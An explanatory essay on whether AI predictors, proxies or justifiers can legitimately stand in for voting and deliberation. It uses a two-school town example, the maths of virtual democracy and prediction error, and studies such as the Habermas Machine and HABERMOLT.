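# Whether AI systems can legitimately stand in for voting and deliberation

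## Collective decisions, legitimacy, and three ways an AI could replace the process

Towns, states, firms and clubs all make collective decisions, which bind every member of the group, including those who disagreed. They usually do so by voting, discussion, or both. AI systems already help people carry out this process, for example by summarising comments submitted to a public consultation. An AI system that replaced the process would be a *stand-in*. A stand-in could predict how people would have voted, so that nobody needs to vote. It could vote or argue on a person's behalf, or it could decide first and then give people reasons to accept the decision. The philosophical question is whether a stand-in's decisions can have the same moral standing as decisions that people reach by going through the process.

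In Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise", the United States of 2008 has replaced ordinary elections with a computer called Multivac. It takes in most of the current information about economic and political conditions and works out which candidate would win. According to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), Multivac cannot measure some social influences, so it picks one representative citizen and questions him about the country's mood, asking for instance what he thinks of the price of eggs. Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, is the citizen required by law to serve, and he worries that people will blame him for a bad result. Afterwards he is proud that Americans have, through him, exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise".

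Nobody voted, not even Muller, who never chose a candidate. It is harder to say what the country loses without a vote. If Multivac always names the candidate who would have won, the country gets the president it would have elected anyway, without the cost of an election.

Asimov probably took the idea from UNIVAC I, a computer that correctly predicted the result of the 1952 presidential election. But ballots still decided that election, and counting them showed that the prediction was right. In the story, no count follows Multivac's forecast, so the country has lost both its votes and its way of checking the machine. If we assume that Multivac is accurate, the lack of a check is no longer a problem, but the votes are still missing, and anyone who objects to that has to explain why they mattered.

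### A town with two schools

A smaller example is a town of 10,000 voters that can no longer afford both of its schools, Hill School and River School, and must close one. The town could hold a referendum, in which every voter may vote on which school closes. Or it could convene a citizens' assembly of, say, 100 residents chosen by lot, who would hear from teachers, parents and the bus company, argue over several weekends and then vote.

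The referendum works mainly by *aggregation*, which means using a rule to turn many individual votes, rankings or judgements into one collective decision. The result depends on the rule as well as the votes. Suppose 5,200 residents vote to close Hill and 4,800 vote to close River. Under simple majority rule, Hill closes. Now suppose the town had decided to count parents' votes twice, and that 400 of the votes to close Hill and 1,100 of the votes to close River came from parents. The same votes now produce totals of 5,600 for closing Hill and 5,900 for closing River, so River closes.

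The assembly adds *deliberation*, in which people reach a decision by exchanging reasons and may change their minds. A resident who arrives wanting to close River may learn that its pupils would face an hour on the bus, and vote the other way. Real procedures mix voting and deliberation, since the assembly ends in a vote and weeks of argument come before most referendums. Theorists disagree about which matters more, but a system that replaces the referendum has to get only the residents' votes right, while one that replaces the assembly also has to get right what the members would have said to one another and who would have been persuaded.

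### Legitimacy, and what people confuse with it

Closing Hill School is an exercise of power over the families who voted to keep it. They must send their children elsewhere and keep paying taxes that support River. *Legitimacy* is the moral standing of a decision or decision-maker that makes it permissible to impose the decision on people who disagree with it. Philosophers mostly discuss the legitimacy of states, but the concept applies just as well to a municipality, as the entry "Legitimacy" in the *Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy* notes.

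Some theories add a duty to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes three readings of a state's legitimate authority. On the weakest, the state is morally justified in coercively imposing its rule, but nothing follows about what citizens owe it. On the middle reading, its directives create duties to obey. On the strongest, it has a right to rule, and citizens owe their obedience to the state itself. The philosopher David Estlund uses *authority* for the moral power to require action and *legitimacy* for the permissibility of using coercion to enforce it. In the town, the council might be permitted to lock the doors of Hill School even if the parents have no duty to stay away from a sit-in. A critic of stand-ins could accept that a stand-in's decision is legitimate in Estlund's sense and still deny that anyone has to obey it.

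*Perceived legitimacy* is the degree to which people believe that a decision is legitimate. Surveys and experiments can measure it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts his view that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, whether out of tradition, trust in a leader or trust in the law. This helps explain why people obey, but it cannot settle whether they should. If a clerk falsifies the referendum count and nobody finds out, the whole town may wrongly regard the closure as legitimate. The losers of an honest count make the opposite error when they are sure that somebody rigged it. The two ideas are still somewhat connected. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which is different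 from their believing it legitimate.

A correct decision can also lack legitimacy. Suppose closing River would do less harm to the town's children by any sensible measure. A resident who broke into the town hall and ordered River closed would have picked the right school but would still have no standing to close it. Philip Pettit makes the same distinction for states, arguing that a state that imposes even a just social order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate. John Rawls agreed that legitimate institutions can be unjust, but he thought just institutions were always legitimate. So even philosophers who separate justice from legitimacy disagree about how far a good enough result can make a decision legitimate.

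That dispute divides two families of theory. *Proceduralism* is the view that legitimacy depends at least partly on how a decision was made, whatever its quality. Pure proceduralists think it depends only on how the decision was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legitimacy quotes Thomas Christiano's statement of their position: "The results are made legitimate by being the results of the procedure." If a fair referendum closes the better school, a pure proceduralist regards the closure as regrettable but legitimate. Other proceduralists hold mixed views. Estlund requires that a procedure do better than a coin toss at finding good decisions and that its justification be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Proceduralists also disagree about which feature of a procedure matters. The main candidates include equal standing, control and the exchange of reasons.

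*Instrumentalism* is the view that only the quality of a decision procedure's results can justify it. This view does not in itself favour or oppose democracy. Some instrumentalists defend voting because they think it produces better laws. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall hold that a society may give up some political equality if doing so brings it closer to equality overall. Some defenders of democracy also count its effects on the characters of those who take part as results. An instrumentalist could therefore favour holding the school referendum for what residents learn by arguing about it. But if a stand-in leaves the town better off on every count that matters, an instrumentalist cannot object to it merely because the residents did not make the decision.

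### The three stand-ins

A *predictor* computes what a process would have decided, so that nobody has to run it. The town gives it past election results, survey answers and the addresses of families with children, and it forecasts that 5,200 people would vote to close Hill and 4,800 to close River. The council then closes Hill without holding a vote. Multivac is a predictor that also questions one person. One way to build a predictor is *virtual democracy*, which learns a model of each voter's preferences, predicts the votes on a new question and aggregates the predictions.

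The council has to specify which process the predictor should predict. It could choose the referendum as it would really go, including the misinformation of a local campaign, or it could choose the assembly. It could also choose *idealised deliberation*, the deliberation that people would conduct if they were better informed, had more time and reasoned better, which no town has ever held. A related target is *hypothetical consent*, meaning agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. This idea goes back at least to Kant, whose test for a law was whether everyone subject to it could have consented to it.

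An *AI proxy* is a model of one person's views that votes or argues in that person's place. For the school decision, each resident might answer a long questionnaire and let a language model learn from the answers. Then 10,000 proxies would vote, or 100 of them would hold the assembly's debate in text. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes a more ambitious proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, in which every citizen trains a personal bot and the bots negotiate legislation with one another, reducing or even replacing the role of politicians. Virtual democracy also models people one by one, but as a predictor it estimates how each resident would vote, whereas a proxy casts a vote in the resident's name.

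A *justifier* makes a decision and gives the people affected reasons they are expected to accept. It would read the school budgets, the enrolment forecasts and every letter from parents, conclude that River should close, and send each family an explanation. It does not have to follow the majority. The closest example in the literature is Lechterman's imagined "algocrat", a system that governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good and treats citizens' preferences as one input among others. The algocrat does not have to explain itself, so it is a justifier only if it also gives reasons to the people it governs.

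Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Jamie Susskind's "data democracy" would infer what people want from data on their daily lives, such as their travel, purchases and online searches. Lechterman points out that a supercomputer could then pick policies to satisfy those wants. This is close to a predictor, but it estimates what people want, which may differ from how they would vote. For example, a resident who drives past River School every morning may still vote to close it.

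"Correct" means something different for each kind of stand-in, and the meanings are easy to confuse. A predictor is correct if it names the school that the process would have closed, even if closing that school would be foolish. A proxy is correct if it votes as its own resident would, and a correct total does not show that the proxies are correct. If 1,000 residents who want Hill closed have proxies that vote to close River, and 1,000 who want River closed have proxies that vote to close Hill, the total is exactly right even though all 2,000 proxies voted against their residents' wishes. A justifier is correct if it closes the school that ought to close, which is a much stronger claim and one that no ballot could confirm.

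### Where assistance ends

Most AI projects in this area are meant to help. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that apply large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) to democratic deliberation and decision-making, mostly from the year or so after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. The models had four roles: summarising what people wrote, aggregating opinions into statements that many could support, representing individuals, and facilitating discussion. An AI proxy represents an individual in a vote. Summarising and facilitating normally assist the process. Aggregating could assist the process or replace it, and the label alone does not show which.

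A better test is whether a human decision still settles the outcome. It does if an LLM condenses 3,000 letters about the schools and the councillors then debate and vote, or if an LLM keeps the assembly's discussion on topic and the assembly then votes. In "Franchise", Muller's answers affect the result, but neither he nor anyone else decides who becomes president, so Multivac replaces the vote.

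The same software can assist a collective decision or stand in for it, depending on how people use its output. In a project by Konya and colleagues that Lazar and Manuali describe, an LLM drafted policies from the points on which participants disagreed least. Experts and participants then revised the drafts, and at the end the public could vote on each policy and on the whole set. If the first draft had been adopted without the revisions and the vote, the LLM would have stood in for the process.

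A tool that passes the test can still do harm. Lazar and Manuali worry that LLM summaries capture the most common points well but miss rare, important ones, such as a warning from a few people whom a policy would seriously hurt. Such an omission could change the council's vote on the schools. But the councillors still make the decision, even if the information they use is flawed, and a councillor who suspects an omission can read the letters.

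The harder cases are those in which a human formally decides but exercises little judgment. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a student's literature review, relays a warning from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price that people who oversee algorithmic decisions often "rubber-stamp" them. They may also explain the decisions afterward without understanding how the algorithm reached them. A mayor who signs whatever the predictor produces has not decided which school closes. For the test to mean anything, the people who sign must have the time and information to form their own view, and their refusal must stand. Their record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a council that has followed the predictor fifty times out of fifty may have stopped thinking or may have considered each case and agreed.

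The residents might also have voted, years earlier, to let a predictor handle all school closures. They would then have chosen how the town decides, but not that Hill should close, so the predictor is still a stand-in. Whether the earlier vote makes its decisions legitimate is a separate question. How fully the predictor replaces the town's own decision also depends on how easily people can overturn the result. If any fifty residents can force a referendum within a month, the town is close to deciding for itself. But if reversal takes a two-thirds vote of the council within three days, the predictor is deciding, whatever the town calls the arrangement.

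## Predicting a vote from models of the voters

The council could forecast the school referendum as pollsters do, by estimating the total without predicting any one resident's vote. Virtual democracy instead models each voter and adds up the predicted votes. This is more work, but it lets the town check later which residents' votes were predicted correctly.

### From comparisons to a collective choice

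Before any real decision comes up, the town asks each resident to choose between two imaginary options, and repeats this for at least a few dozen pairs. One choice might be between a school closure that adds 20 minutes to the average pupil's bus ride and saves 300,000 dollars a year, and one that adds 35 minutes and saves 400,000. A program then fits a model to each resident's choices. When a real question arises, the program describes the real options in the same terms, predicts how each resident would rank them, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

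In symbols, x is the list of numbers that describes an option (here, minutes and savings), and βᵢ is a list of weights for resident i, one for each number. The resident's score for the option is the weighted sum βᵢ·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error to each score, normally distributed with variance ½. The probability that resident i picks option x over option z is then

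P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. To fit the model, the program looks for the weights that make the resident's actual answers most probable. That means maximising the sum of log Φ(βᵢ·(xⱼ − zⱼ)) over all the comparisons j, where xⱼ is the option the resident chose and zⱼ the one they rejected.

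Suppose one resident's answers give a weight of −0.05 for each extra minute on the bus and +0.3 for each 100,000 dollars saved. If closing Hill would add 20 minutes and save 300,000 dollars, it scores −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1. If closing River would add 35 minutes and save 400,000 dollars, it scores −1.75 + 1.2 = −0.55. The difference is 0.45, and Φ(0.45) is about 0.67, so the model gives her a 67% chance of voting to close Hill. However, the model includes only the factors somebody listed. If she would vote to save River because her late husband taught there, the model can't represent that reason.

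### Cars and food donations

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to self-driving cars. Its data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices there. Each option was a list of 23 numbers that described, for example, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were children, doctors or dogs.

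A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model. They proved that if this one model describes the population, its highest-scoring option is a winner under nearly every standard voting rule, so the designer doesn't have to choose a rule. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten.

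Those figures compare one set of models with another, so they don't measure the accuracy of the predicted votes. The team acknowledged that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in those dilemmas. It could test the fitting step only on simulated voters, whose preferences it had set. The fitted models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per simulated voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real visitors had made about 14 comparisons each, which the team conceded might be too few.

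Averaging can also let one confident prediction outweigh two uncertain ones. Take three voters, two of whom have a 58% chance of preferring x to z, while the third has an 84% chance of preferring z. Adding up the probabilities gives x about 1.3 votes out of three, so z wins even though two of the three lean towards x. The averaged weights give the same answer. This result is reasonable if the two voters are torn. But 58% can also mean that they have made up their minds and the model has too little data to predict their choice with more certainty, in which case they lose because of the missing data.

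The next application was much smaller and closer to the people involved. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers, so choosing a recipient partly meant choosing between equity and efficiency.

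Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants from among the donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. The participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and the date of the last donation. They could also write explicit scoring rules, and redo the comparisons if writing the rules had changed their minds. Each participant then saw how the learned model and the hand-written one behaved and chose the one that better represented their views. These models therefore reflect views that people partly worked out while building them, which a model fitted to old survey answers cannot do.

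For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by *Borda count*. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins. The dispatcher saw the resulting list with an explanation. The system only assists dispatchers as long as they use their own judgement, but a dispatcher with 100 donations to place has good reason to just choose the top recipient.

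The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and on past donations the algorithm spread food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. The models predicted individual comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy, according to Noothigattu and colleagues. But the clients who ate the food had no models, so better accuracy would not have given them a vote. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

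### Which voting rules withstand prediction error

Even at 90% accuracy, some of the predicted rankings will be wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would still give the result that people's true rankings would have given. They assumed that each voter has a true ranking σ* and that the program predicts a ranking σ with probability

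Pr(σ) = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z,

where d counts the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and φ lies between 0 and 1. The closer φ is to 0, the better the predictions. Statisticians call this the Mallows model. It makes small mistakes common and large ones rare: a program will often swap two options that a voter ranks next to each other, and will almost never swap the voter's first choice with the last.

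They proved that Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option beats another by a sufficiently wide gap in average score, the chance that the predicted rankings reverse them is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε can be made as small as one likes by requiring a wider gap. The chance of a reversal shrinks exponentially as voters are added. This is because swapping two neighbouring options in one voter's ranking moves each of them by only one point, and over many voters such errors largely cancel.

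The second theorem concerns rules that follow pairwise majorities. Whenever the majority preferences do not run in a circle, these rules rank one option above another if most voters do. They include several that specialists admire, such as Copeland's method and the Kemeny rule. Kahng and colleagues proved that none of them is robust, and an example based on their proof shows why. Suppose 100 residents rank ten possible sites for a new school. Fifty-five put site A first and site B second, while 45 put B first and A last, so A beats B by 55 to 45. If φ is ⅓, the program swaps neighbouring options a quarter of the time, so it wrongly puts B above A for about 14 of the 55. It almost never reverses A and B for the other 45, because they rank the two sites so far apart. It therefore predicts that B beats A by about 59 to 41.

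In this example, the program predicts everyone equally well in the sense that φ is the same for all 100 residents. But when the choice is between A and B, it correctly predicts 75% of A's supporters and nearly all of B's, and that difference is enough to reverse the majority.

This doesn't mean that a town should switch to Borda count. In this example, the true rankings give B 845 Borda points and A 495, so Borda count would have chosen B even without errors. A rule is robust here if it gives the same answer on predicted rankings as on true ones, and Borda count can do that while overriding a majority. Kahng and colleagues cautioned that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because the rules measure an option's lead in different ways. If a town committed to majority rule switched to Borda count, it would be changing how it decides in order to make its decisions easier to predict.

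With only two options, Borda count and majority rule always give the same result, so choosing between them cannot help with the school vote. The first theorem does not help much either, because it protects the result only when the gap is wide, and the school vote is split 52 to 48. The theorem also assumes that φ is the same for everyone, so it does not cover a program that predicts some voters better than others.

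### Choices among real policies

The food study covered a narrow problem its participants knew well. Political choices are harder to predict, because proposals come as text and cover subjects from taxes to pharmacies. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested LLMs on these choices, as a step towards finding out whether the personal bots Hidalgo had proposed could work.

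During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred. The data covered 267 participants, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. For half of the participants, the team turned each choice into a short text giving the person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, the two proposals, and the one chosen. They fine-tuned six LLMs (trained the existing models further) on these texts, then had the models predict the other half's choices.

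The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 69%. Guessing would score 50%. A harder baseline to beat is the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always want Lula's proposals and conservatives always want Bolsonaro's. The LLMs beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the bundle rule could not make a prediction, but the LLMs were still right between 65% and 77% of the time, so they had evidently learned something beyond party loyalty.

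These models represent individual voters less closely than the ones in Pittsburgh. In this test the LLM was given a person's demographic profile but none of their past choices, so it would predict the same vote for any two people with the same profile. It models a kind of voter, and it is hard to call it a proxy for either person. The predictions could also change when the order of the two proposals was reversed, and some models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

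The team calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, among all 267 participants. They then tested how well a small sample of participants could reproduce those win rates, with and without LLM predictions added. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, had an R² of roughly 30%, where 100% would be a perfect match. Adding predicted choices for further participants raised R² to about 75%. For a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. This is a real improvement, but it was measured on 267 volunteers, not on Brazil's population as a whole. A good match across 67 proposals also does not guarantee the right winner in a close contest between two of them.

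All of these figures describe models that are now old. Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, includes the Brazilian study as its first chapter, with the same six LLMs, and then turns to modelling political parties and to attacks on AI-run deliberation. The 77% figure therefore shows what small models could do with a demographic profile, not the limit for a system built in 2026. Newer models may well do better, particularly if they also learn from each person's past choices, but the Brazilian results cannot show by how much. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions in any case. For the town, how any remaining errors are distributed matters just as much.

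### Why the average can mislead

Suppose the predictor is right about 75% of the town's residents, whichever school they want to close. Of the 5,200 who would vote to close Hill, it correctly counts 3,900. It also wrongly adds 1,200 of the 4,800 who would vote to close River. The predicted total for closing Hill is 5,100, or 51%, which is still a majority.

Now suppose the model is right about 70% of the residents who want to close Hill and 80% of those who want to close River. It correctly counts 3,640 votes to close Hill and wrongly adds 960 from residents who want to close River, for a total of 4,600, or 46%. The model therefore wrongly predicts a vote to close River, even though its average accuracy has hardly changed.

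If p is the true share for closing Hill, a is the accuracy among the people who want that, and b is the accuracy among those who want to close River, the predicted share is pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). With p at 52%, four predictors give these results:

| Accuracy on those who would close Hill | Accuracy on those who would close River | Average accuracy | Predicted share for closing Hill | School closed |
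|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 51% | Hill |
| 70% | 80% | 74.8% | 46% | River |
| 80% | 70% | 75.2% | 56% | Hill |
| 85% | 90% | 87.4% | 49% | River |

The predictor in the last row is much more accurate than the one in the first, but its predictions would close the wrong school. When a and b are equal and above 50%, errors shrink the majority's lead but reverse it only by chance. If the errors are independent, a 75% predictor has about a 1% chance of getting this referendum wrong in a town of 10,000. In a citizens' assembly of 100 that would split 52 to 48, the chance is more than a third.

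Unequal accuracy can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the town collected its comparisons in spring, and in summer an engineer's report on Hill School's roof persuaded several hundred people to switch from closing River to closing Hill. The predictor would still count them as favoring closing River. Because these errors all favor the same option, they would not cancel out, however many voters there were.

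If the town knew that a was 70% and b was 80%, it could correct the total by working backwards from the predicted 46% to the true 52%. But if it believed that a was 72%, the same calculation would give 50%, a tie. To know both accuracies to within two points with 95% confidence, the town would have to ask about 2,600 residents, a quarter of the electorate, how they would really vote, which is the work the predictor was meant to avoid.

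### Whose votes the predictor gets wrong

A predictor can favour one side overall even if it is equally accurate about both sides within each group of voters. In one version of the example, half of the town's voters have a university degree. Among those without one, 3,200 want to close Hill and 1,800 want to close River. Among the graduates, 2,000 want to close Hill and 3,000 want to close River. The totals are still 5,200 and 4,800. If the predictor is right about 80% of graduates and 70% of everyone else, whichever school they want to close, it forecasts 4,980 votes to close Hill and 5,020 to close River.

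Errors have diluted one group's votes more than the other's. At 80% accuracy, a group keeps 60% of its lead for the school it prefers to close, and at 70% it keeps 40%. Each graduate therefore has one and a half times the influence of a neighbour without a degree. If the council had proposed counting graduates' votes one and a half times, residents would at least have known and could have objected, as they could to the rule that counted parents twice.

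In the Brazilian study, all six LLMs predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without one. Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on balanced groups before making these comparisons, so the political gap is unlikely to be due to there being more liberals than conservatives among the participants. They suspect that LLMs may have particular trouble representing people who write little of the text the models learn from, such as remote communities without internet access.

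Gudiño and colleagues cite a study of opinion surveys by Santurkar and colleagues that found a different pattern. In that study, LLMs came closest to the views of young, low-income moderates who had not finished high school. The two studies used different models and different questions, so their results need not conflict. But a town cannot assume that its model will mispredict the same groups as another model did, or the same groups on schools as on taxes. To find out, the town would have to collect real votes from each group on the question at hand and compare them with the predictions.

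## Simulating deliberation with AI representatives

To replace the citizens' assembly, the town would need AI proxies that take part in the discussion as the members would have. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) calls such proxies "digital representatives" and proposes that a proxy is good if putting it in a person's place leads the process to an equivalent outcome.

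### The same outcome as a standard

In the formal model, each participant i has a type θᵢ, which describes their preferences over the possible outcomes, and a behaviour πᵢ, which gives the probability of each thing they might say in each situation. A *decision mechanism* τ takes the current situation and everyone's remarks and produces the next situation, and this repeats until the process ends. The mechanism could be a voting rule, or a mediator who drafts a compromise and invites comments. Together, the group's behaviour π and the mechanism τ determine a probability distribution over final outcomes, f(π, τ).

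Let π* be the behaviour of the real group and π̃ its behaviour once proxies have replaced some or all of the members. The strictest standard would be cloning, where the proxy has to make every remark with the same probability as the person, in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues thought this asked too much. If a resident would have said that an hour on the bus is too long for a six-year-old, and her proxy makes the same point in other words, the wording matters only if it changes the result. But a proxy that comes close to the person remark by remark can still go wrong, because each small error affects what happens next. They therefore compared the ends of the process. If V(π, τ) is the list of payoffs that the participants can expect from the final outcome, the proxies' score is

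max L(V(π*, τ), V(π̃, τ)),

where L measures how far apart the two lists are. The maximum runs over all the mechanisms and ways of measuring payoffs under consideration, so it picks the case in which the proxies do worst. Jarrett and colleagues call this score "representativity", although a higher score means worse representation.

How demanding the standard is depends on which mechanisms it covers. If it covers only the school referendum, a proxy that votes against its resident's wishes counts as a perfect representative, because one vote doesn't change which school closes. A proxy that talks nonsense also passes if the mechanism ignores what it says.

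Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 recorded sessions in which groups of three to five people in the UK discussed a political question through an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion, the mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The team fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques, then tested them on people and questions not in the training data.

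On a wealth tax, for example, one participant agreed that some tax should be mandatory but warned that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger model wrote much the same thing, while the smaller one only approved of the draft. When critiques by the fine-tuned models replaced one person's critique, or everyone's, the group's estimated agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all. Critiques from the same models without fine-tuning lowered estimated agreement significantly.

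These results are encouraging, but the proxies had a small task. They could read the person's own opinion on the question and only had to write a critique based on it. A model estimated the agreement scores, and nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new statements. When only one critique was replaced, a larger model's comparison of the resulting statements showed little difference between good and bad proxies, probably because the mediator's statements tended not to reflect unusual critiques anyway. Jarrett and colleagues wrote that they intended their proxies for simulation and did not advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

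### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle*, known to economists since the 1970s, describes a case in which a stand-in provably produces the same outcome as the original process. It is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information. An equilibrium of a procedure is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. By the theorem, for any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a second procedure in which people only report their private information, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same.

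The proof builds a machine that plays everyone's strategy for them. Suppose two people bid for a painting in sealed envelopes, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each knows what the painting is worth to her, but only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. In equilibrium each bids half her value, so someone who values the painting at 80 dollars bids 40 and beats a rival who values it at 60 and bids 30. Suppose they instead report 80 and 60 to a machine, which halves both numbers and bids for them. The same person wins and pays the same price. Neither can expect to gain by lying. If the first bidder reported 70, the machine would bid 35, which she could have bid herself in the original auction, where 40 was her best bid.

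The theorem is about outcomes and incentives. Economists use it to work out which outcomes are achievable, not to argue for abolishing auctions, and it doesn't imply that bidders lose nothing when a machine bids for them. Similarly, if digital representatives would close the same school as the assembly, that makes their decision as legitimate as the assembly's only if nothing but the outcome matters. That assumption needs its own argument.

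The machine in the theorem also has advantages over an AI proxy, because people tell it their private information directly and it uses that information exactly as they would have. If it bid 60% of each reported value instead of half, a bidder who values the painting at 80 dollars would do better to report about 67. Similarly, someone who thinks her proxy will argue badly for her has a reason to misreport her views to it.

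### Predicted preferences in systems with human participants

Some systems already predict people's preferences while those people are still taking part. One is Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, the mediator in those recorded sessions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

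The system contains two models. One reads all the participants' opinions and writes many candidate statements, for example 32. The other, a *personalised reward model*, predicts how strongly each participant would agree with each statement. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise comparisons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call this a "simulated election" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and report that it contributed more than any other part of the system to people's approval of the statements.

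*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that participants themselves then rank the four statements that did best in the simulated election. They write critiques of the winner, rank the revised statements, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one. A human vote therefore settles the outcome, and the Habermas Machine assists the group in the sense that matters here. But if it wrote 32 candidates, the predictions removed 28 before anyone read them. If the reward model mispredicted some participants' preferences, the statement the group would have liked best may be among the 28. This risk is real because the Schulze method belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found vulnerable to prediction errors.

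Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the Habermas Machine's process isn't deliberation as its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, understands it. Participants write and rank alone and never answer one another's arguments. In Habermas's account, people exchange competing positions, may still disagree at the end, and can always reopen the question, whereas the machine has to produce a statement. Palomo Hernández adds that it treats people's preferences as already formed, when deliberation should let them form new ones.

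The last objection is only partly right. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that participants often changed their views and that groups ended up less divided. But participants had read a machine's synthesis of the others' opinions, and none had to defend a view to someone who rejected it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the process deliberation, but it doesn't show that the result is illegitimate, since voters in a secret ballot don't answer one another either.

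*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) relies more heavily on prediction. It presents a method for turning many free-text opinions into a short list of statements that represents the whole group proportionally. The method sends a language model two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* is a request to predict how well a given statement would capture a given person's view. A *generative query* is a request for a new statement that a group of a certain size would rate as highly as possible.

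With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible, and assigns it to the 20 people who the model predicts will like it most. It then repeats the step with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers every query perfectly, the resulting list satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers any statement that someone could write, not just those on a ballot.

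They applied the method to the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion, then showed the five resulting statements to 100 other people. They matched each of these people to one statement, and 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, while only one felt less than "well" represented. However, Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants liked the statements about as much when a language model wrote them directly, without the elaborate procedure.

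Here nobody votes on which statements go on the list. The second sample rated the list after it was finished and could not reject it. This does little harm if the list is a summary for a legislature to read. If a council adopted the statements as policy, the language model's predictions would have replaced a vote. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using such systems for binding decisions, and suggest using them to help people see what they and others think.

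### Proxies that take part while people are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that goes further by letting AI proxies take part without their users. A proxy interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it seems to have enough information about, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate statements. It can also add a statement of its own. The site picks the winning statement using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever a proxy joins or a user makes a change.

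Users don't have to take part, but they can edit the memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose proxies had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The site treats silence as approval in either case, so it cannot show that these users endorse the opinions it published in their names.

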